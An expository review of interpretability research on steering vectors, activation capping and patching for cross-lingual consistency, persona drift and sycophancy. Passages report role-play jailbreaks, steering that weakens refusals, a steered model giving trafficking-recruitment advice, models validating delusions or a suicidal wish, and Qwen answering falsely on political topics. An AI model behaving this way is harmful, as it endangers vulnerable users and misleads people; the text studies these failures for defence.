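A model can give different answers to the same factual question depending on the language of the prompt. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) measured these differences and tried to reduce them by steering.

The answer to each question is one fact about a person or place: country of citizenship, languages spoken, religion, occupation, capital, city of origin or country of origin. Manev asked four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick) these questions in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean, and collected ten answers at temperature 0.8 and ten at 1.2. GPT-5.1 converted the answers to a standard English form, so "Deutschland" and "Germany" count as the same answer.

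Ten answers give a rough probability distribution. Manev compares the distributions p and q for two languages by their Jensen–Shannon distance. If m is the average of p and q, and H is entropy in bits, then

distance = √( H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q) )

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, if a model always answers "Russia" in English but answers "Russia" and "France" equally often in German, the distance is 0.56.

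The average distance ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. Among the relations, it was highest for occupation (0.405) and lowest for capital (0.125), as expected, since a country usually has one capital but a person can have several occupations. Some of the distance is sampling noise. Two sets of ten draws from the same 50/50 distribution are about 0.15 apart on average, and the noise is larger with more possible answers. But noise probably can't explain why Bulgarian and Korean are more than twice as far apart as Spanish and Swedish.

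For the steering experiments, Manev used only Gemma 3 12B, three target languages (German, Spanish and Bulgarian) and questions on which the English answers differed from those in the target language. The method has four steps:

1. Pair answers that the model gave in English with answers that it gave in the target language.
2. Turn each pair into an English multiple-choice question, with the two options in random order. Run the question once with the target-language answer filled in and once with the English one, and record the residual stream h at the answer token in layer L.
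3. Average the differences over all pairs: v = mean of (h with the target-language answer − h with the English answer).
4. While the model answers an open question in English, add v, multiplied by a strength, to the residual stream in layer L at every position after the prompt.

Manev tried three rules for the first step. Suppose that the model, when asked for the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, answers "Russia" or "Soviet Union" in English and "Russia" or "France" in German. The rules then give these pairs:

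| Version | Rule | Pairs (suppressed → favoured) |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | Use only questions where the two lists share no answer | None, because "Russia" is on both lists |
| v1 | Use every combination except identical answers | Russia → France, Soviet Union → Russia, Soviet Union → France |
| v2 | Use every combination | The same three, and Russia → Russia |

In v1, the method favours "Russia" in one pair and suppresses it in another. If the activation for "Russia" is about the same in both, the two cancel and the average points from "Soviet Union" to "France". The extra pair in v2 subtracts an answer from itself, so it should add little except noise. Manev blames such pairs for v2's weaker results, but this explanation is doubtful for steering, because v1 and v2 vectors built from the same questions should point in nearly the same direction.

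For each language and version, a search over 720 settings (48 layers and 15 strengths) picked the one that did best on separate validation questions. The chosen layers ranged from 24 to 47 and the strengths from 2 to 30. The test sets were small, averaging 8 subjects per language for v0 and about 25 for v1 and v2. If the validation sets were similarly small, some of the variation in the chosen settings is probably noise.

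The comparison method was a persona prompt that tells the model to take the perspective of a typical person who was born, grew up and lives in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. The table gives the distance between the English answers and those in the target language (lower is better). A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

| Target language | Version | No change | Persona prompt | Steering |
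|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | v0 | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754† |
| Bulgarian | v1 | 0.583 | 0.490† | 0.504† |
| Bulgarian | v2 | 0.484 | 0.394† | 0.473 |
| German | v0 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.636 |
| German | v1 | 0.524 | 0.396† | 0.436† |
| German | v2 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.421 |
| Spanish | v0 | 0.778 | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Spanish | v1 | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |
| Spanish | v2 | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.433 |

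On new questions of the kind the steering vector was built from, steering did about as well as the persona prompt, which was a paragraph of instructions. Averaged over the nine rows, the prompt lowered the distance by 0.069 and steering lowered it by 0.066. Neither method had a significant effect in Spanish.

### Agreement with another language is not truth

Manev's vectors pull the English answer towards the answer in the other language, whether or not that answer is right. Both answers may be correct, as when a person has two citizenships and the model prefers a different one in each language. If the model's Bulgarian answer is false and its English one true, a method that worked perfectly would copy the mistake into English. Manev built a separate check for correctness, but the main results measure only how closely the distributions match, so they can't show how often mistakes were copied.

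The choice of target also limits the method. Each language has its own vector, and an English answer that matches the Bulgarian one may be further from the German one. No single English answer can match three languages that disagree. Getting the same answer in every language would require a common target, most obviously the correct answer where there is only one. LF-Steering comes closer to this because its contrast pairs set correct answers against incorrect ones.

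### A new task, and questions that needed no correction

To test whether the vectors work on a different task, Manev wrote 150 two-choice questions in English about everyday customs, 50 for each language. One asks whether you sit down to dinner at about 7 or about 10 in the evening. The model chose the option typical of the target country on 49 of the 150 questions with no intervention, 50 with steering and 129 with the persona prompt.

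The test favours the prompt, though, because the persona prompt includes where you live, and a question about "your" dinner has no right answer without that information. The test also measures consistency only indirectly, since it compares the model's answers with what people in the country are supposed to do, not with what the model answers in their language.

This failure may be due to the training data rather than to steering. Manev also fine-tuned small adapters on the same pairs of factual answers, with a method that raises the probability of the favoured answer relative to the suppressed one. The adapters also scored 49 out of 150. A few contrasts about citizenship and occupation probably contain too little information about dinner times for either method to use. Adapters trained on the questions about customs did move the factual answers in the intended direction in all nine cases,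 although only two of the changes were significant.

The vectors also affected ordinary questions, where the model had needed no correction. On these, steering increased the average distance to the target language by 0.018, while the persona prompt reduced it by 0.003. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the match on 182 subjects and improved it on 36, and the Spanish vector worsened it on 234 and improved it on 58. The average gain on the disputed questions was 0.066, so adding the vector to every question makes the model less consistent overall if ordinary questions outnumber disputed ones by more than about four to one.

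Steering can also have side effects that may matter more than lost consistency. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for a harmless trait can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports that steering can weaken the effects of safety training.

The evidence on the four kinds of transfer is uneven:

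| Transfer to | Steering for consistency | Steering for other traits |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Tested by Yang and colleagues and by Manev, with gains in both cases | Tested widely, with results that depend on the trait |
| A new task | Tested only indirectly, on Manev's questions about customs, with no gain | Tested under changed prompts, where vectors often lose effect |
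| A new language | Untested in these studies, since each of Manev's languages had its own vector | Untested in the studies below |
| A new model | Untested in these studies, which steered one model each | Tested on up to 36 models, but with related methods |

For new models in particular, then, we have to rely on experiments on other traits. A later section covers the results of methods that train the model instead of steering it.

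### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering works for some behaviours and not others. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat, as Yang and colleagues did, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun averaged the difference in layer 13 activations over 250 pairs of examples and tested the resulting vector on 500 other questions.

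The outcome measure is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. (A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities.) Steering works on a question if it raises this gap. A vector can raise the average gap but lower it on many questions, so Braun also measured the share of questions on which steering lowered the gap. This share matters more for consistency than the average does, because a vector that pushes some answers towards the behaviour and others away from it can introduce new disagreements.

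Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One is how well the individual differences agree in direction. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and v the average of all dᵢ:

agreement = mean over i of (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

This is the average cosine similarity between a difference and the vector. Take two invented datasets with two pairs each:

| Differences | Average v | Agreement |
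|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

Both datasets give the same steering vector, but in the second, most of the difference between the two answers is in a direction that averaging removes. In Braun's least steerable sets, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of example. Braun projects every training activation onto the line through the two class means and computes

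d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class along that line. If both classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, a d′ of 4 leaves about 2% of examples on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d′ of 1 leaves about 31%.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both correlated with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, and the correlations were statistically significant. They come from one model and don't prove that scattered differences cause the failures. But the check takes little compute, because it needs only the activations used to build the vector.

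More examples would probably not improve a poor vector much. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to work better on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

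Anyone who builds a consistency vector could compute both measures before steering. Agreement would probably be low for vectors like Manev's, since the step from "Soviet Union" to "France" has little in common with the step from "actor" to "singer". Changes of wording could also make a vector less effective. Braun cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that vectors tend to lose their effect when the prompt differs from those that produced them, and a vector for paraphrases has to work on such prompts.

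### The same recipe in other models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three uses mean-difference vectors like those above. They share with them the hope of finding where a model does something and intervening there:

- **DoLa** compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those that an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It aims to make answers more factual.
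- **Function vectors** sum the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task. The researcher adds this sum to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples.
- **Task vectors** are activations from a prompt with five worked examples. They overwrite the activation at the same layer on a prompt with no examples, which makes this a form of activation patching.

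The original DoLa experiments used only Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models, with the best settings for each. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose for two (Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B), stayed the same for five and fell for three. The largest drop was from 44% to 39%, for Qwen 2 72B.

For the other two methods, the team used eleven simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words. A vector succeeds if it brings the model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt close to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached each level.

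| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The results in the second row are optimistic because the function vector settings were chosen as the best of many combinations, using just 50 test words per task. Even so, nearly half of the combinations fell short of 90%.

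One reason may be that different models use different numbers of attention heads for the same task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, a function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. If another model's response to paraphrases depends on as many heads, editing 25 components, as Yang and colleagues did, would miss most of them.

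Da Silva and colleagues compared features of the models, including the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and the type of attention, but found no clear pattern that explained the differences. Size did help task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. Further training after pretraining tended to help function vectors but hurt task vectors. For now, it seems the only way to find out whether a method works in a new model is to try it.

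### Detecting correct reasoning without improving it

Yang and colleagues assumed that a good place to fix a problem is where it can be detected. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested a similar assumption for correct reasoning. They trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and may go back when a series of steps fails. A program can work out whether the target is still reachable, so every intermediate step has an exact label.

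Linear classifiers predicted from the activations whether the model's final answer would be right. Their AUROC was above chance early in the solution and reached about 0.94 by the end. The score near the end is less impressive because the model has written most of its solution by then, and the activations may simply reflect whether the steps so far have worked.

The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction: the weights of a classifier, the mean difference between correct and incorrect cases, and a vector optimised directly to make correct final answers more probable. They ran the same 256 test problems with and without steering. These are three of the results for attention heads:

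| Direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
| Classifier weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

No configuration improved more than 5 of the 256 answers in this comparison. Even the best result, 5 answers better and 3 worse, is what one would expect from random changes. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, at least five of eight would get better 36% of the time. The figures for harm are equally uncertain, since at least seven of ten would get worse 17% of the time.

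Steering at other layers, positions and strengths did not reliably improve results either. When Nwadike and colleagues steered repeatedly during a solution, more answers changed, but mostly for the worse. The directions still affected the model's behaviour, including the length of its solutions and how often it backtracked. A 3-million-parameter model trained on one game may differ greatly from a general language model, so this result shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often. It agrees with the COMPASS finding on attention heads.

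Steering that leaves accuracy unchanged can also make consistency worse. The mean-difference vector made five wrong answers right and four right answers wrong. A comparison of average scores would show only the net gain of one.

### Models that recover while the steering continues

A steering vector is usually constant, but the model's later layers and the text it has already written can counteract the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models away from the question they were answering. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while boosting an SAE feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, while the steering was still on. A judge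 model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

The team calls this endogenous steering resistance. They used 38 "explain how" prompts and adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The count includes only restarts that the model announces in words, so it would leave out any unannounced recoveries.

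To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers found 26 SAE features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question or belongs to another one. Setting these features to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar strength didn't reduce it. The share of responses that restarted and improved also fell, from 3.8% to 2.8%. The features therefore contribute to the restarts, but three quarters of the repeated attempts remain without them.

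Much of the effect comes from the off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response as if it had written it. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model evidently doesn't need to detect the steering to correct itself, since reading off-topic text in its response is enough.

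Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The team scored how relevant the steered model's text was under three conditions:

| What came before the scored text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Any on-topic text helps, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the wording of the correction provides better context than an ordinary passage, or because the restart causes further changes inside the model. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

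The same steering vector, applied at the same strength, can dominate the first paragraph of a response and have much less effect on the third. A test that scores only the first few words may therefore record a different answer from one that scores the whole response. Instructions in the prompt can also change the vector's effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, repeated attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A consistency vector tuned under one system prompt could therefore behave differently under another.

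The risk is probably smaller when steering for consistency than these figures suggest. McKenzie and colleagues pushed the model towards unrelated subjects, hard enough to ruin most first attempts, and restarts were most common in a narrow range of strengths. A vector that moves the model from one plausible answer to another produces no obviously misplaced text to trigger a restart. It may still meet more resistance in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that mean-difference steering loses effect as models in the Llama 2 family grow. A strength that works in a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to the strength a much larger one needs.

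## Limiting activations to hold the assistant character steady in long conversations

A constant steering vector acts on every token, including those that need no correction, and Manev found that this can make ordinary answers less consistent. Activation capping changes only activations that fall below a set level. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Assistant Axis* to counter persona drift, in which a chat model stops behaving like the helpful assistant its developers trained and takes on another character.

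### Deriving the axis

The team worked with three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model they took these steps:

1. Choose 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and write five system prompts for each. (A system prompt is text that the model reads before the user's first message.)
2. Ask the model 240 questions under each prompt, for example how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gives 1,200 answers per character.
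3. Have GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each answer is fully in character, partly in character or neither.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the in-character answers, which gives a vector for each character.
5. Ask the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none, and average again to get a vector for the plain assistant.

The axis at a given layer is

a = (mean activation of the plain assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played characters)

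and v is a scaled to length 1. This is a mean difference, like most steering vectors. The projection h·v measures how far an activation h lies towards the assistant end.

Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the character vectors vary most, and found that it was similar to the axis. This matters because a mean difference between any two sets of text gives some direction. In the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two is above 0.71 in all three models. The plain assistant sits 3% of the range from one end of this second direction, but well inside the range on the next nine directions.

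Much of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The main directions in Gemma's base model are nearly the same as those in the assistant-trained version. When the team pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional work such as therapy or consulting. The assistant end therefore probably represents a helpful professional in general, as well as an AI system.

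### Which conversations move a model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation were associated with high projections. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular authorial voice were associated with low projections.

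The user's latest message mattered most to where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Its content explained 53–77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Drift could still build up gradually, because what a user writes reflects the earlier conversation.

A low projection is also moderately associated with more harmful answers. The researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various characters, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39–0.52. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. But the demon character gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

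### A floor instead of a constant push

The capping rule, h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v, raises any projection below the floor τ to exactly τ. Here is how it compares with a constant steering vector, for τ = 5:

| Projection before | After capping | After adding 3v |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 |

Capping and adding the constant vector both raise the lowest activation to 5, but adding the vector also raises the other two above 5. Neither method changes the component of h perpendicular to v. For example, if v = (1, 0), capping changes h = (2, 4) to (5, 4).

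To choose the threshold τ, Lu and colleagues took the projections of 912,000 responses from their earlier experiments and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving capabilities. They report that the average plain assistant response also falls at about this point. This is puzzling because nearly all of the 912,000 responses came from prompts for characters or personality traits, yet about three quarters of them would have to be more assistant-like than the average plain assistant response. The percentiles may instead be counted from the most assistant-like end of the scale.

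Capping is more selective than adding a constant vector, but it changes some activations even when a conversation hasn't gone wrong. The floor is close to the assistant's own average, so many activations in ordinary replies must fall below it.

Lu and colleagues found that capping a single layer was not enough to produce useful effects, but they did not test why. A likely reason is that every later layer adds its output to the residual stream and can lower the projection again. Capping several consecutive layers, each with its own axis and floor, repeats the correction.

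### What capping changed

The capping experiments used Qwen and Llama. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The main test used 1,100 prompts with instructions to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. If this relative reduction applied equally across that range, roughly 26–35% of the prompts would still succeed.

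To check whether capping harmed the model's abilities, the team used four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They report no loss of performance, and some settings scored slightly higher than the unmodified model.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using the same jailbreak prompts and benchmarks that produced the results, and they added up the changes across benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. In a related experiment, switching the software that ran the models lowered scores by 2–3%, so differences of that size are weak evidence of capping's effect.

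There is much less evidence on long conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed four with capping on, one of which began with a jailbreak. In one conversation, a user believed they had uncovered a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen's reply assured them that they were not losing touch with reality, while the capped version's reply was hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama's reply without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested talking to other people.

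The replays used the original user messages, which were replies to the unmodified model. A real user would have responded to the capped model's answers, so the conversation might have gone differently. Four examples also can't show how often replies are out of character. The team didn't test output consistency in the sense used so far, for example by asking the same factual question in turn 1 and turn 15.

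### A reminder in the prompt

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied drift in much longer conversations and tried a remedy that needs no access to activations. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents or similar tools. At chosen points they copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. Their main test has five questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language is.

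Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that opens with "I don't have personal preferences" scores high, and one that just picks Python scores low. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text minus the average score after the real session, with both texts the same length.

For the comparison of 23 models, they used one session of 1,242 turns and measured most models at 12 points in it. In 17 models the gap was at least 0.30. These are the results for the four Anthropic models, with the scores after a short reminder in the last column:

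| Model | After filler | After the real session | Real session plus reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Opus 4.1 has practically no drift gap, but only because it talks freely about its preferences in both conditions. A score can be steady but low, as with agreement between paraphrases. It is also debatable whether a low score is bad, since someone who asks for a favourite language may well want a straight answer.

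The reminder, about 78 tokens long, tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, and then gives a bare one-line command as an example reply. It raised Opus 4.1's score by almost two points even though that model had lost nothing that needed restoring, which doesn't fit Ding and colleagues' description of the reminder as restoring the assistant's manner. The reminder also states the expected answer to several of the test questions, so a high score partly reflects the model following a recent instruction.

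Controls on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 help separate these effects. The average score was 1.54 with no reminder, 1.90–2.16 after exchanges in the same format on unrelated topics, and 2.91 after the reminder. Any short, orderly exchange therefore helps a little, and the rest of the gain comes from the reminder's content. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session and once just before the question, worked just as well (2.99). The reminder's effect also lasted, with Sonnet 4.5 still scoring 3 after 20 further exchanges.

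Drift occurred even without long sessions. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Summarising the earlier conversation, as coding agents do when it gets too long, made almost no difference.

The size of the gap depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judge models, with a combined estimate of 0.04. When scored by the main judge, newer models differed widely in tests from September 2026, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

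The drift was also limited to certain kinds of answer. On simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap between real sessions and filler. The drift affected formatting more. When asked for one command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

### What capping adds to a reminder

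A reminder is the obvious first choice for keeping the tone steady. It uses only a few dozen tokens and works on models whose weights are private. Capping requires access to the activations, plus an axis and a floor for each layer.

Capping could be more useful than a reminder when the prompt itself is the problem, as in a jailbreak. A reminder is text, so a hostile user can tell the model to disregard it, but no instruction can turn off a floor on activations. This is an inference, since Ding and colleagues didn't test the reminder against jailbreaks and Lu and colleagues didn't compare capping with a reminder.

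Ordinary text can partly restore the assistant character without limiting activations. In the replayed conversation that began with a jailbreak, the unmodified Qwen was playing a broker of insider information. After several practical questions, its projection returned to the assistant range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. Since the latest message largely predicts the projection, a reminder just before a reply would probably raise it too.

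Raising the projection also might not fix the kind of drift that Ding and colleagues measured. They added a constant vector to layer 32 of Qwen 3 32B after a coding session, at four strengths including zero. The projection on the assistant axis recovered as the strength increased, but the score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24. This shows that the projection can rise without the model's answers becoming more assistant-like. It doesn't show that capping would fail, because capping sets a floor at layers 46 to 53 instead of adding a constant vector at one layer.

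The two studies may be measuring different things. Lu and colleagues found coding conversations stable on the axis, while Ding and colleagues found changes in manner after coding sessions, including in Qwen 3 32B. If the projection stays high during such a session, capping would change little. Researchers could compare the methods directly by running the same conversations with capping, a reminder, both and neither, and scoring harm as well as tone.

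### What a fixed floor could get wrong

Many people want a model to leave its default character, for instance to write a villain's dialogue or rehearse a difficult conversation. Requests for a specific voice were among those that lowered the projection, so capping would often act on them. In the insider trading example, the capped Qwen still took the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives. That was right there, but a novelist might not want a villain who does the same. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or harmless role-play, so capping's effect on them is unknown. The projection also can't be used to tell the angel from the demon, because both are about equally far from the assistant.

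The floor also comes from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where Qwen 3 32B's plain replies in 31 languages fall relative to the published floor for layers 46 to 53. The average reply was above the floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, it was below the floor before any drift, and typically furthest below in the languages with the least text on the web.

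A cap tuned in English would therefore push hardest on ordinary replies in languages such as Swahili. Yoo and colleagues measured only where the activations lay and didn't run a capped model, so nobody knows how much the answers would change. If they changed a lot, the cap could create new differences between languages. The researchers also relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

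The axis also varies by language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two runs in English. But strong steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers by a similar amount whether the axis came from English or from the language of the prompt. Adjusting the floor for each language may therefore be more urgent than adjusting the direction.

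Finally, the standard for the axis is the model's default behaviour, including any faults. Without a jailbreak, the three models that Lu and colleagues tested still gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the harmful questions. In one of their steering examples, Qwen was told to play the head of a trafficking ring and asked about finding suitable targets. Steered towards the assistant end of the axis, it dropped the criminal's voice but answered with polite recruitment advice, including how to identify people who may be vulnerable.

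Yoo and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that Qwen 3 models refuse to answer or answer falsely in Chinese on politically sensitive topics, even though they know the answer. If such habits are part of the default character, capping might strengthen them, much as consistency training can strengthen an existing fault. No one has tested whether capping does this.

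## Copying activations from a clean prompt, and training a model to reproduce them

Capping holds activations to a level that researchers calculated beforehand from many other responses. Another approach uses the model's activations on a clean prompt as the target for the wrapped version, which makes sense if the model answers the clean prompt well.

The simplest way to use them is activation patching, which copies them into the run on the wrapped prompt. In October 2025, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used patching to test whether clean activations would stop sycophancy. In their example, the clean prompt asks "What is 2+2?" with the options 5 and 4, and the wrapped prompt first says that the user likes the first option. The test works like this:

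1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the residual stream.
2. Find the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the cue comes first, these include the whole question.
3. Run the model on the wrapped prompt, but overwrite the activations at the shared tokens with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model answer, and check whether it picks the option the user suggested.

Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with only layer 20 patched, and 86% with every layer patched.

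The 86% is about as high as the score could go. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the questions right without a cue. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time, so a model that ignored the cue would avoid the user's wrong answer about 87% of the time.

Patching every layer was almost bound to reach that level, because it makes the activations at the last position of the prompt identical to those in the clean run, and the model computes the first token of its answer from them. Only later tokens, which can still attend to the cue, could come out differently. The result for layer 20 is more informative: patching that layer alone recovered 16 of the 37 points. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the several layers after the patch evidently still use information from the cue through attention.

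Patching is not usable in a product because it needs a clean version of every prompt, without the irrelevant cue. Anyone who has that version can simply give it to the model. In a real conversation, nothing marks which words are the irrelevant cue. Patching can only test whether the model would answer properly if it had the right activations.

### Does a smaller difference inside mean a smaller difference in the answer?

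Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations in one layer for two wordings of a question, and let f(h) be the log-probability of a particular next token, usually the correct option. If h₀ and h₁ are close, then

f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇f(h₀) is a vector that gives the rate at which f changes with each number in h₀. The size of a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so, to the same approximation,

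|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the two activations are identical, the right-hand side is 0 and the wording doesn't affect the answer. If they are far apart, the answer may or may not change. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the activations differ by a vector of length 5. The bound is then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A difference of (3, 4) reaches this bound, since 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, but a difference of (4, −3) has no effect, since 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

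In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the activations for different wordings grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move the activations for paraphrases further apart, whereas an image classifier they trained moved those for pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. By their measure, typing errors usually moved the activations further than stray spaces or punctuation did, and swapping in synonyms moved them least.

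The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but seem not to have done this for the language models. A language model's residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between two vectors even if the angle between them stays the same. The approximation is reliable only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. For larger differences, the real change in the answer can exceed the "bound".

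They also ran a more direct test, in which they replaced the activation for one wording at a chosen layer with the activation for another wording, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They call this activation steering, although it overwrites activations just as patching does. The table gives the results for Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions. The last column converts the average gap into a ratio of probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

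| Where the overwrite took place | Average gap in log-probability of the correct answer | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through the model | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The gap shrank at every depth, and more at deeper layers, in all 11 tested models and on all four sets of multiple-choice questions. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2.

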